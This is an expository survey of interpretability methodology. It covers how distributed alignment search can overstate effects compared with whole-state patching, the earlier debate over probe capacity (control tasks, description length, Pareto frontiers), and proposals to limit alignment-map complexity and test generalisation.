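Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching, which copies the whole hidden state at a site, as a reference for what DAS learns at the same site. Researchers can measure the effect of whole-state patching without knowing the mechanism, and the effect comes entirely from the network because no learned map is involved.

Let $\Delta$ be the source's hidden state minus the base's, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which says how much the output changes per unit of movement in each coordinate. The output here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, meaning that one ignores the curvature of the network's function, whole-state patching changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. If one splits the space into perpendicular directions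 $d_1, d_2, \dots$, their effects add up to that of the whole:

$$\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

If the state changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (1, 1), the whole change has an effect of 2 − 1 = 1. The first coordinate alone has an effect of 2, which is larger only because it leaves out the second coordinate's effect of −1.

The rest need not contain an opposing signal of its own. If the state change is (1, 0) and the gradient is again (1, 1), the whole effect is 1, and the second coordinate doesn't change at all. But patching along the direction halfway between the state change and the gradient has an effect of 1.21. It moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the source and the base are identical. For a single pair of inputs, this halfway direction always has the largest effect of any single direction. Compared with the whole, that effect is

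$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the state change and the gradient, as long as it is below 90 degrees. In the first example this gives a maximum of 2.08.

### Changing only the training objective

The standard loss for DAS, cross-entropy, encourages large effects. It reaches zero only when the patched network assigns probability 1 to the algorithm's answer, even if the network assigns a lower probability to its own answer when run on the source input. Until then, training can lower the loss by raising the probability of the algorithm's answer further.

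Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks each. They first patched the last token's hidden state just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call the effect of replacing the input the total effect. They trained single directions with either cross-entropy or the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect on each pair, using the same random starting points for both losses.

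When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times the total effect, depending on the model. When trained with squared error to match the total effect, its median distance from that target was 3%. This closeness is expected, but it shows that the excess is avoidable in these networks. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average state change and the gradient was about 80 degrees. At that angle, the formula allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole change.

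Testing on new inputs doesn't expose the excess if it occurs on all of them. In indirect object identification with two names, DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect on unseen templates in all 13 models tested.

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one site usually produces only part of the total effect. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and predicted a verdict. Copying the verb's whole state in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, but patching one learned direction there produced 86%. Most of the direction's effect came from a change in attention, since it fell to 9% when Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the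 base run.

At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Training with a squared-error loss whose target was the total effect didn't remove them. At sites inside the network, the target has to be the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. With that target, the effect of the direction DAS learned was close to the whole-state effect.

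*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026) starts from the premise that the strong objectives used in fine-tuning make interventions prone to overfitting and sometimes produce unnatural text. Its method for changing a model's behaviour, Concept DAS, keeps the swap from DAS but trains the patched model to match the source run's full next-token probability distribution. A blog post about the method, *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, compares this training to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output in another context.

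In the tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz, this objective usually ended near the total effect just before the output, with medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times that effect, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Inside the network, it produced effects at 3,720 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. The source run's final output is the wrong target for a site that contributes little to that output.

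*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* takes another approach, adding a contrastive loss to the behavioural one. For that term, it chooses the best map by a distance between distributions instead of by IIA. If such a term keeps patched states close to natural ones, it might exclude some dormant pathways, but it would help less against a parasite feature whose patched states are already natural.

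### Comparing scores with whole-state patching

The excess also affects published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks methods on 29 linguistic tasks by how strongly their interventions change the output. DAS came first, with a typical score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions of base and source, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed the error, probes and differences between class averages scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than every other method.

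CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On selectivity, DAS typically beat whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models, so DAS's lead in the main ranking is poor evidence that it locates variables better. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map of effects for one model, and their results supported the benchmark's account of how that model processes words such as *any*.

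When DAS has a larger effect than whole-state patching, the difference shows up in IIA only some of the time. If whole-state patching already gets every answer right, a stronger effect can't improve the score. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 sites. At 8,800 of these, its accuracy was also significantly higher, with a median of 33% compared with 16% for whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check. Researchers first measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. They then report the learned effect as a multiple of the larger of these two effects, and don't count any excess over that larger effect as extra evidence about the site. If whole-state patching has no effect, they don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. In every case, they also hold attention fixed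 to see how much of the effect depends on it. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

This check doesn't settle whether a direction is genuine. The spurious direction in the three-neuron network passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The direction for the order of names in GPT-2 Small's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, so it fails, even though Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it.

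A more basic limit for causal abstraction is that copying everything from the source is a sensible reference only when the correct answer after a swap is the source's own answer, as it is in these experiments. Many algorithms predict a different answer. In the hierarchical-equality example, the base and the source both give False, but copying only the second equality should give True. In the carry example, the source's answer is 29, but the answer after the swap should be 81. In these cases, swapping a genuine variable has to work better than copying the whole state, because the rest of the source's state pushes the output towards the wrong answer.

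The control with other numbers is more useful for such variables. Researchers can train the same class of maps so that the variable has effects no plausible algorithm predicts, then compare the scores. This doesn't require a definition of "causally unrelated", and it would have cast doubt on the carry even without the plot or the ablation.

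## The earlier debate over how powerful a probe may be

Researchers had already proposed a control for probes in 2019, which was to train a model on a meaningless pattern and compare its score with its score on the real pattern. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a network's hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. To test whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each word's tag from its hidden state and measures the accuracy on other sentences.

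In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to studies of word vectors in 2015. Researchers took a probe's high accuracy to mean that the hidden states were of good quality, that the information in them was readable, or sometimes that the network used that information. Belinkov notes that they often left these terms undefined.

### When the probe does the work

Suppose a layer copies the input sentence. A probe as large as a good part-of-speech tagger could learn to tag words from that layer, even though the network hasn't computed parts of speech and may never use them. More generally, a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn any property of the input from a layer that preserves all the input's information. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the property.

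It doesn't help to ask how much information the hidden states contain. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information about a property. If $S$ is the sentence, $R$ the hidden states computed from it and $T$ the property, then

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No layer holds more information about parts of speech than the sentence does, because a network can only discard information or rearrange it into a more convenient form.

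Experiments supported this worry. In 2018 Zhang and Bowman found that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. If *dog* is given a verb tag, it counts as a verb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word, and it can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data.

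They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks. The probe's selectivity, which CausalGym also reports, is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones.

The network was ELMo, a language model from 2018. It gives each word a fixed vector (layer 0) and then passes these vectors through two recurrent layers, which add information from the rest of the sentence. These are the results for the first recurrent layer.

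| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons is 0.1 points more accurate on real labels, but it also learns nearly all the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

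The last row shows that counting weights can be a misleading way to measure capacity. The paper gives the size of that probe's hidden layer as 10 neurons in one place and 45 in another. Even with 45, it has only about 48,000 weights, compared with about 46,000 for a linear probe, yet it memorised more random labels than either linear probe.

Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second recurrent layer and 20.6 on an untrained network, whereas its accuracies of 96.6% and 96.3% suggest that training had achieved almost nothing in that layer. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and Hewitt and Liang propose that this clue is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information the network computed from context to reach the same accuracy.

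The control has a weakness, because the score on random labels depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. A hidden state that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag. This mattered in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose prompt-based method reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite.

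Hewitt and Liang thought that a researcher might sometimes prefer a more flexible probe to a linear one. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time. The more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning that it did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. They still thought that the bilinear probe missed some of ELMo's information about syntax.

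### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex it is. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the hidden states and the property:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a word's tag without the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss in bits, which can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the tag, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. For English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word, and the best probe on a multilingual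 version of BERT left 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contain about 3.38 bits of information about the tag, which a weaker probe would have underestimated.

From this point of view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found linguistic structure or merely learned the task, because both amount to predicting $T$ from $R$. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that memorise poorly, even though much of knowing a language is memory.

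Their definition has an awkward consequence. Different sentences almost certainly give different hidden states, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. In that case no information has been lost, and the inequality becomes an equality:

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

BERT's hidden states then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained transformer's hidden states, given the injectivity results discussed earlier, and would be true of an encrypted copy of the sentence. Under this definition, the network encodes every property that the sentence determines, and no experiment is needed to show this. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and called the search for syntax, so defined, "nonsensical".

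The theorem of 2025 starts from the same assumption of injectivity, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions. One of these strips the context from a hidden state, leaving a vector that is the same for a word in every sentence. The difference in information between the hidden state and this fixed vector shows how much the context contributes. In English, the difference was 0.16 bits with fixed vectors from fastText. The estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages. The negative estimates must be errors from imperfect training, because removing context can't add information. Even with perfect probes, though, the difference would measure how much context helps in tagging a word, which is a fact about the language and not about the network.

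Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and in experiments. The deeper disagreement was about what a probe should measure. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any, and urged others to define ease of extraction precisely.

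### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020) offered such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when $p$ is 0.99.

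Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however, so a fair total has to include the cost of conveying it. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. With 45 possible tags, each one costs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits.
3. Both of them train the probe on these labels and arrive at identical copies.
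4. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, which takes the total to 0.2%. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

If the first block has $t_1$ labels, there are $K$ possible labels, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after training on the first $i$ blocks, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(\text{labels in block } i+1\big).$$

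If the hidden states follow a simple pattern, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks take few bits to send, but they still take many bits if the probe has to memorise words one at a time. The table shows results for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Sending all the labels without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels (kilobits) | Code, random labels (kilobits) |
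|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, probably because a word's fixed vector determines its random tag but not always its real one. Selectivity would therefore be negative. Yet the code for the random labels was about 75% longer, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random labels in this layer, but none produced a shorter code for them.

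Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the probe's weights directly as part of its length and removes neurons that add more length than they save. For layer 1, this left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers with the real labels, but 272 and 260 with the random ones. The measurement thus determined the probe's size, so the researcher didn't have to choose it.

Description length separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On another set of part-of-speech labels, accuracy in layer 1 was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for a copy with random weights above layer 0. The online code was 192 kilobits long for ELMo and 294 kilobits for the copy. But these lengths depend on the type of probe and training procedure chosen beforehand, because different choices make different patterns easy to learn. The theory doesn't determine which to use.

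### Accuracy against complexity

Later in 2020, a different group that also included Tiago Pimentel argued in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal. Maximising accuracy alone turns probing into the ordinary engineering of good taggers. Insisting on very simple probes gives absurd results, because the best representation for them is often one that encodes only word identity, with one coordinate per word. A simple probe can use little except the word's identity, and this representation supplies it in the plainest form. For English, looking each word up in the training data tags 86% of words correctly.

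One proposal was to train many probes and plot their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the set of such probes forms a frontier. Researchers can then compare two representations by their frontiers, or by the area under each, instead of choosing one probe in advance.

The frontiers for part-of-speech tagging didn't show an advantage for BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both fastText and the learned version of the word-identity representation beat it at every level of complexity, with complexity measured by the size of a linear probe's weight matrix. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy. When the probe had to recover the full grammatical structure of sentences, BERT's area for English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT did better in all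 five languages except Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

For parsing, they measured complexity by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels in its training data. They also considered the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A limit on rank excludes some functions, while a penalty on the norm only makes training less likely to find them. They noted that one could "hack" a description-length measure by choosing assumptions that favour a preferred probe, and called the evaluation of a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

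A frontier also leaves the hardest choice to the researcher, which is how complex a probe may be. It shows how much accuracy improves as complexity increases, but not the point at which the probe, rather than the network, becomes responsible for the result. If two frontiers cross, which one ranks higher depends on how much complexity the researcher allows.

### Linear and non-linear probes since then

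By 2022 this work had made it hard to defend reporting a probe's accuracy without a baseline, such as random labels or an untrained network. Researchers still had no agreed measure of a probe's complexity, and recent papers continue to handle the choice of probe differently. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the arguments on both sides and uses a probe with one hidden layer of 50 neurons as a compromise.

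Other researchers train both linear and non-linear probes. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate, but both kinds gave the same ranking of two models and the same rise and fall across layers. The paper therefore relies on linear probes. This agreement supports comparisons between models or layers, but it gives less support to the claim that any single layer represents a property. Belinkov had already pointed out that such agreement can disappear when one compares selectivity instead of accuracy.

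*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a large gap between linear and non-linear probes as a sign of non-linear encoding. There is some precedent for this in a 2021 study, cited by Lee and colleagues, in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

But a gap can also arise when the probe combines features that the network encodes separately. For example, a small non-linear probe can compute the XOR of two bits that the network stores. In the Othello network discussed earlier, non-linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones, perhaps by combining whether a piece belonged to the current player with which color that player had.

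Linear probes aren't a safe default either. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they too can score highly on random control tasks, because hidden states have so many dimensions. Their results also vary with regularisation, the optimiser and the data split. It is still unclear why linear probes work as well as they do. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls the existing evidence largely descriptive and proposes an explanation based on the networks' architecture.

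### From presence to use

All these measures concern what a probe can extract from a network, but the network may never use that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. Yet for one type of network, a probe recovered tense from the hidden states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training sentences had mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was almost the same, at 82.9%.

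Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. In a related experiment on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the probe's accuracy for the same type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%. Either way, the probe's success wasn't evidence that the network needed tense for its task.

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers began to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and measures how the model's predictions change. It found that a property's high probing accuracy didn't mean the model relied on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) aimed at more than measuring the importance of individual parts, and looked for a simpler causal structure that would describe the network as a whole. (Ease of extraction may still be a clue. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues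 in which properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions.)

Such experiments seemed to make the argument about probes unnecessary. When a researcher copies the values of a few chosen neurons from one run to another, the network itself computes the answer, with no trained classifier that could have learned the task. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network must have responded to the copied values.

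DAS reintroduced a trained component, the alignment map. A flexible enough map can supply what the network lacks, just as a flexible enough probe can. Sutter and colleagues present their dilemma as the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, now affecting a method that many researchers had adopted because it was causal. The maps that made the carry change a sum by the wrong number correspond to Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

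Unlike a probe, which only reads the hidden state, an alignment map also writes to it. This makes parasite features and the use of dormant pathways possible, so limiting how much a map can read addresses only part of the problem.

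## Limits on a map's complexity and tests of its generalisation

Researchers can apply the remedies from the probing debate to alignment maps, and none requires a linear map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues encourage researchers to use more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check rigorously for spurious pathways. Researchers could limit the map's complexity or test it on inputs that a memorised table wouldn't cover.

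### Accuracy at each level of complexity

Instead of reporting the IIA of one map, a researcher can report the best IIA that maps of each size achieve. If $C(\phi)$ measures a map's complexity, the curve is

$$A(c) = \max_{C(\phi)\,\le\,c} \text{IIA}(\phi).$$

Repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights gives a baseline curve, $A_0(c)$. The gap $A(c) - A_0(c)$ roughly measures what training added.

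For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, this gap almost vanishes with an eight-layer RevNet, which scored near 100% on both the random and the trained model. IIA can't exceed 100%, so the gap has to close once the map can reach that score even on a random model, whether or not the trained model implements the algorithm. The gap is therefore informative only where the random model's score is still low. It can also be negative, as it was for the two smallest Pythia models, which scored lower after training than before. A random network therefore isn't a neutral baseline. Training also changes how easily a map can read and steer the hidden states.

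Another summary is the smallest map complexity that reaches a chosen IIA. Sutter and colleagues found that this fell as the 410-million-parameter model trained. When the model counts as having acquired the algorithm therefore depends on which maps are allowed. It had the algorithm before training began if maps can have eight layers, but not until the end of training if only rotations are allowed. Its accuracy on the task began to rise in between, at around step 3,000.

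Comparing two algorithms at the same complexity avoids having to choose a cut-off, but their ranking can change with the complexity of the map. On the task based on the distributive law, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And with rotations in networks trained only on the task. With a one-layer RevNet as the map, And-Or-And scored almost perfectly even at a width of 4, while And-Or did not reach a perfect score in the second layer at any width. With ten layers, both scored almost perfectly. Part of the difference may come from reporting averages for the one-layer maps and best runs for the others.

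The simpler maps' scores for And-Or-And rise early in training and then fall. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network first encodes this algorithm simply and later encodes it non-linearly. If they are right, restricting the map to rotations gave the wrong algorithm for the finished network.

### What counts as complex

The main objection to complexity limits is that complexity depends on how one writes a map down. For example, the one-layer RevNet from the Pythia experiments would count as simpler than a rotation if complexity were measured by the number of parameters.

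Description length has the same problem if it counts bits for every weight. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the frozen network and the pairs of inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the algorithm's answers. Without a map, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit. For the algorithm that copies the first object, a RevNet fitted 1,000 interventions almost perfectly, so it could save at most 1,000 bits. Sending its roughly 5,100 weights would take more bits than that, even at one bit each, which correctly counts against the map. But the same accounting would also reject the rotation. It could save at most a million bits on the million interventions used for Pythia, and its 262,144 free parameters would take more than that at four bits each.

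The online code that Voita and Titov used for probes adds description length for slow learning instead of for weights. For alignment maps, it would also add length for training difficulties that are weak evidence about the network, such as the long plateau before the RevNet for the smallest random Pythia model suddenly improved.

One alternative is to count what a class of maps can do. In the XOR network with two neurons, there are twelve swaps between different inputs. Each can give 0 or 1, so there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible tables of results. An unrestricted map can produce all of them. A linear swap changes the answer neuron by

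$$p_1\,\Delta a + p_2\,\Delta b,$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the differences between source and base in the two neurons. The two numbers $p_1$ and $p_2$ therefore determine all twelve results. Working through the thresholds shows that linear maps with a one-coordinate block can produce only 14 of the tables, and rotations only 6, leaving aside exact ties.

This count doesn't change if someone writes the same maps with more parameters. It also shows how likely a perfect score is by chance. If an algorithm's table were chosen at random, some linear map would fit it about once in 290 times, whereas an unrestricted map would always fit it. But the count doesn't determine how rare a fit must be for the network to qualify as implementing the algorithm. A rare fit can also be spurious, since even a rotation can combine two causally unrelated directions.

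Nobody could list all the tables for a language model, so researchers can train the map on a few arbitrary ones and measure how well it fits them, which amounts to a control task.

### Control tasks for DAS

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used such a control for DAS in *CausalGym*. Each of their tasks has two classes of sentence that call for different next words. In one task, a masculine subject calls for *he* and a feminine subject for *she*. They used DAS to learn a single direction from 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 100 others. The control task kept the two classes but replaced *he* with *dog* and *she* with *give*. Patching from a feminine sentence into a masculine one then had to make the model favour *give* over *dog*.

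They measured a patch's effect by the log odds-ratio, which is how much the patch raises the log odds of the source's word over the base's. For both effect and selectivity, they took the best region of the sentence in each layer, then averaged over layers and tasks. The table compares DAS with a linear probe, whose weight vector served as the direction to patch.

| Pythia model | DAS, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, effect | Probe, selectivity |
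|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, subtracting the control effect lowers the score for DAS by three quarters. In the regions where DAS had its largest effects, the control effect must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of *give* over *dog* by about 1,750. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

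Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. The control's design supports this. A probe trains only on the two classes, so its direction is the same whichever words stand for them, and only DAS can adapt to *dog* and *give*. The control therefore measures how well a method can steer the output towards the chosen words, while testing how well it can memorise arbitrary classes would require random classes.

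Subtracting the control score doesn't split the effect into genuine and spurious parts. A high control score means that a strong effect is weak evidence, but the direction that DAS found for *he* and *she* could be entirely genuine even if DAS can also find one for *dog* and *give*.

These figures predate the error that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the benchmark's code. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues applied a similar control to an intermediate variable, the carry, by training maps to make it change a sum by the wrong amount.

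Arora and colleagues also ran DAS at different stages of training and found an effect at every stage, including in a newly initialised model. Even a single learned direction therefore needs to be compared with a random-network baseline.

### New sentences and new names

A memorised table has no entries for new inputs, but a test input can be new in some respects and not in others. When RevNets scored perfectly on random models in indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data.

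In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with separate sets of names for training and testing. They intervened in layer 12, using a RevNet of width 64. For the random model, they could no longer find an alignment. For the trained model, the RevNet still had a perfect IIA, and the rotation had a reasonably high one. In the main text, they mention only the failure with the random model and conclude that generalisation should matter in causal abstraction. The contrast between the two models supports that conclusion more strongly, because the RevNet's results distinguished the trained model from the random one only when the test names were new.

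A likely explanation is that the trained model can already copy whichever name the order indicates, so the map only has to change the order. A random model has no such mechanism, so fitting the map means finding hidden states that make the output layer favour each name. Finding them for *Juana* doesn't help with a name that wasn't in the map's training data.

In the hierarchical equality task, by contrast, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set is new. Even so, the most complex maps scored above 80% on an untrained network, and maps for the distributive-law task often did too. Equality is a rule that applies to any two vectors, so an expressive map that has learned it can also generalise to new objects.

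The random network should be tested on the same new inputs as the trained one. The trained model's success on new names is informative because the random model fails on them, but a score of 80% for the trained model on new vectors would mean little. Sutter and colleagues report the test with new names for only one size of RevNet, so a larger one might still learn a map for the random model that works on new names.

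Testing on new inputs is also less useful for detecting spurious maps in trained networks. The map that made a review's topic control its sentiment worked on new words, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an unused part of GPT-2 Small worked on new names. Once such a map pushes the hidden state in the right direction, the network's later layers can generalise to new inputs.

### Choosing what should be new

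A fair test uses only inputs that the algorithm is meant to cover. The algorithm for indirect objects applies to any two names, so it should still hold for new names, but it doesn't cover sentences with three people. The network must also be able to solve the task on the new inputs, or a low IIA may reflect the network's own mistakes.

New test inputs are useful when they break coincidences in the old ones. Suppose a network copies its first input to the output and ignores the second, but the two inputs are equal in every example. An algorithm that copies the second input then matches the network on every example. The input (1, 0) would reveal the difference, because the network would output 1 and the algorithm 0. No finite test can rule out every coincidence, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm should specify the inputs it covers.

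How far the test should go beyond the training data depends on the explanation's purpose. Geiger and colleagues want the explanation to help predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Feucht and colleagues came close to testing this when they made swaps between months and plain addition, using maps trained separately on each task.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find the inputs for which an abstraction holds. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swapping each variable between them, in both directions, gives the algorithm's answers. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it.

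They illustrate the method with a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3,$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time. At one token in layer 7, DAS found an alignment for the final answer, $o_5$, with an IIA of about 0.78. Most inputs in the group that the search found had $o_1 \land o_2$ false, so that the answer was simply $o_3$. This suggests that the site carries $o_3$ rather than the full answer. The score fits as well, because a site that held only $o_3$ would pass about 81% of random swaps. Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \land o_2$ to the algorithm as a variable, found a near-perfect alignment for it at a later token, and repeated the process to recover the rest of the formula.

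The method takes its map from DAS or another standard search and adds no restrictions of its own. If the map were unrestricted, every pair of inputs would be connected and there would be nothing to diagnose. The search selects pairs that succeed, so high IIA inside a group isn't evidence by itself. The group's size matters more, as does whether the classifier can predict membership for inputs not used in the search.

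### Constraints from outside the search

Theory could also narrow the choice of map before the search begins. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, argues that the lack of constraints on alignment maps makes results hard to reproduce and generalise. It proposes taking constraints from linguistics, with case studies in phonology (the study of sound patterns) and morphology (the study of word structure). The accompanying slides suggest switching a feature for vowel harmony on or off.

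Turkish shows how this might work. The plural ending is *-lar* after a back vowel, as in *atlar* (horses), and *-ler* after a front vowel, as in *evler* (houses). The ending for "in" or "at" follows the same rule, with *-da* and *-de*. If a block represents whether the vowel is a back vowel, changing that block through a map trained only on plurals should also change the other ending. This prediction comes from linguistics, and the map hasn't been trained to satisfy it.

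But this mainly restricts the algorithm. The theorem on unrestricted maps applies to well-motivated algorithms as well as absurd ones, so a map trained on both endings could still be spurious. The approach also requires a good theory of the task, which is easier to develop for grammar than for most of what language models do.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, address the map more directly. They start from a representation whose coordinates already form blocks, one for each high-level variable. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it recodes each block separately, by any invertible function, and then reorders the coordinates. The researcher has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable.

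Mixing blocks can destroy this structure. Take two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block, and let the new coordinates be

$$y_1 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$. This no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value, and recovering $x_1$ takes both new coordinates. (Some changes that mix blocks do preserve a particular abstraction, but each of them spoils at least one other.)

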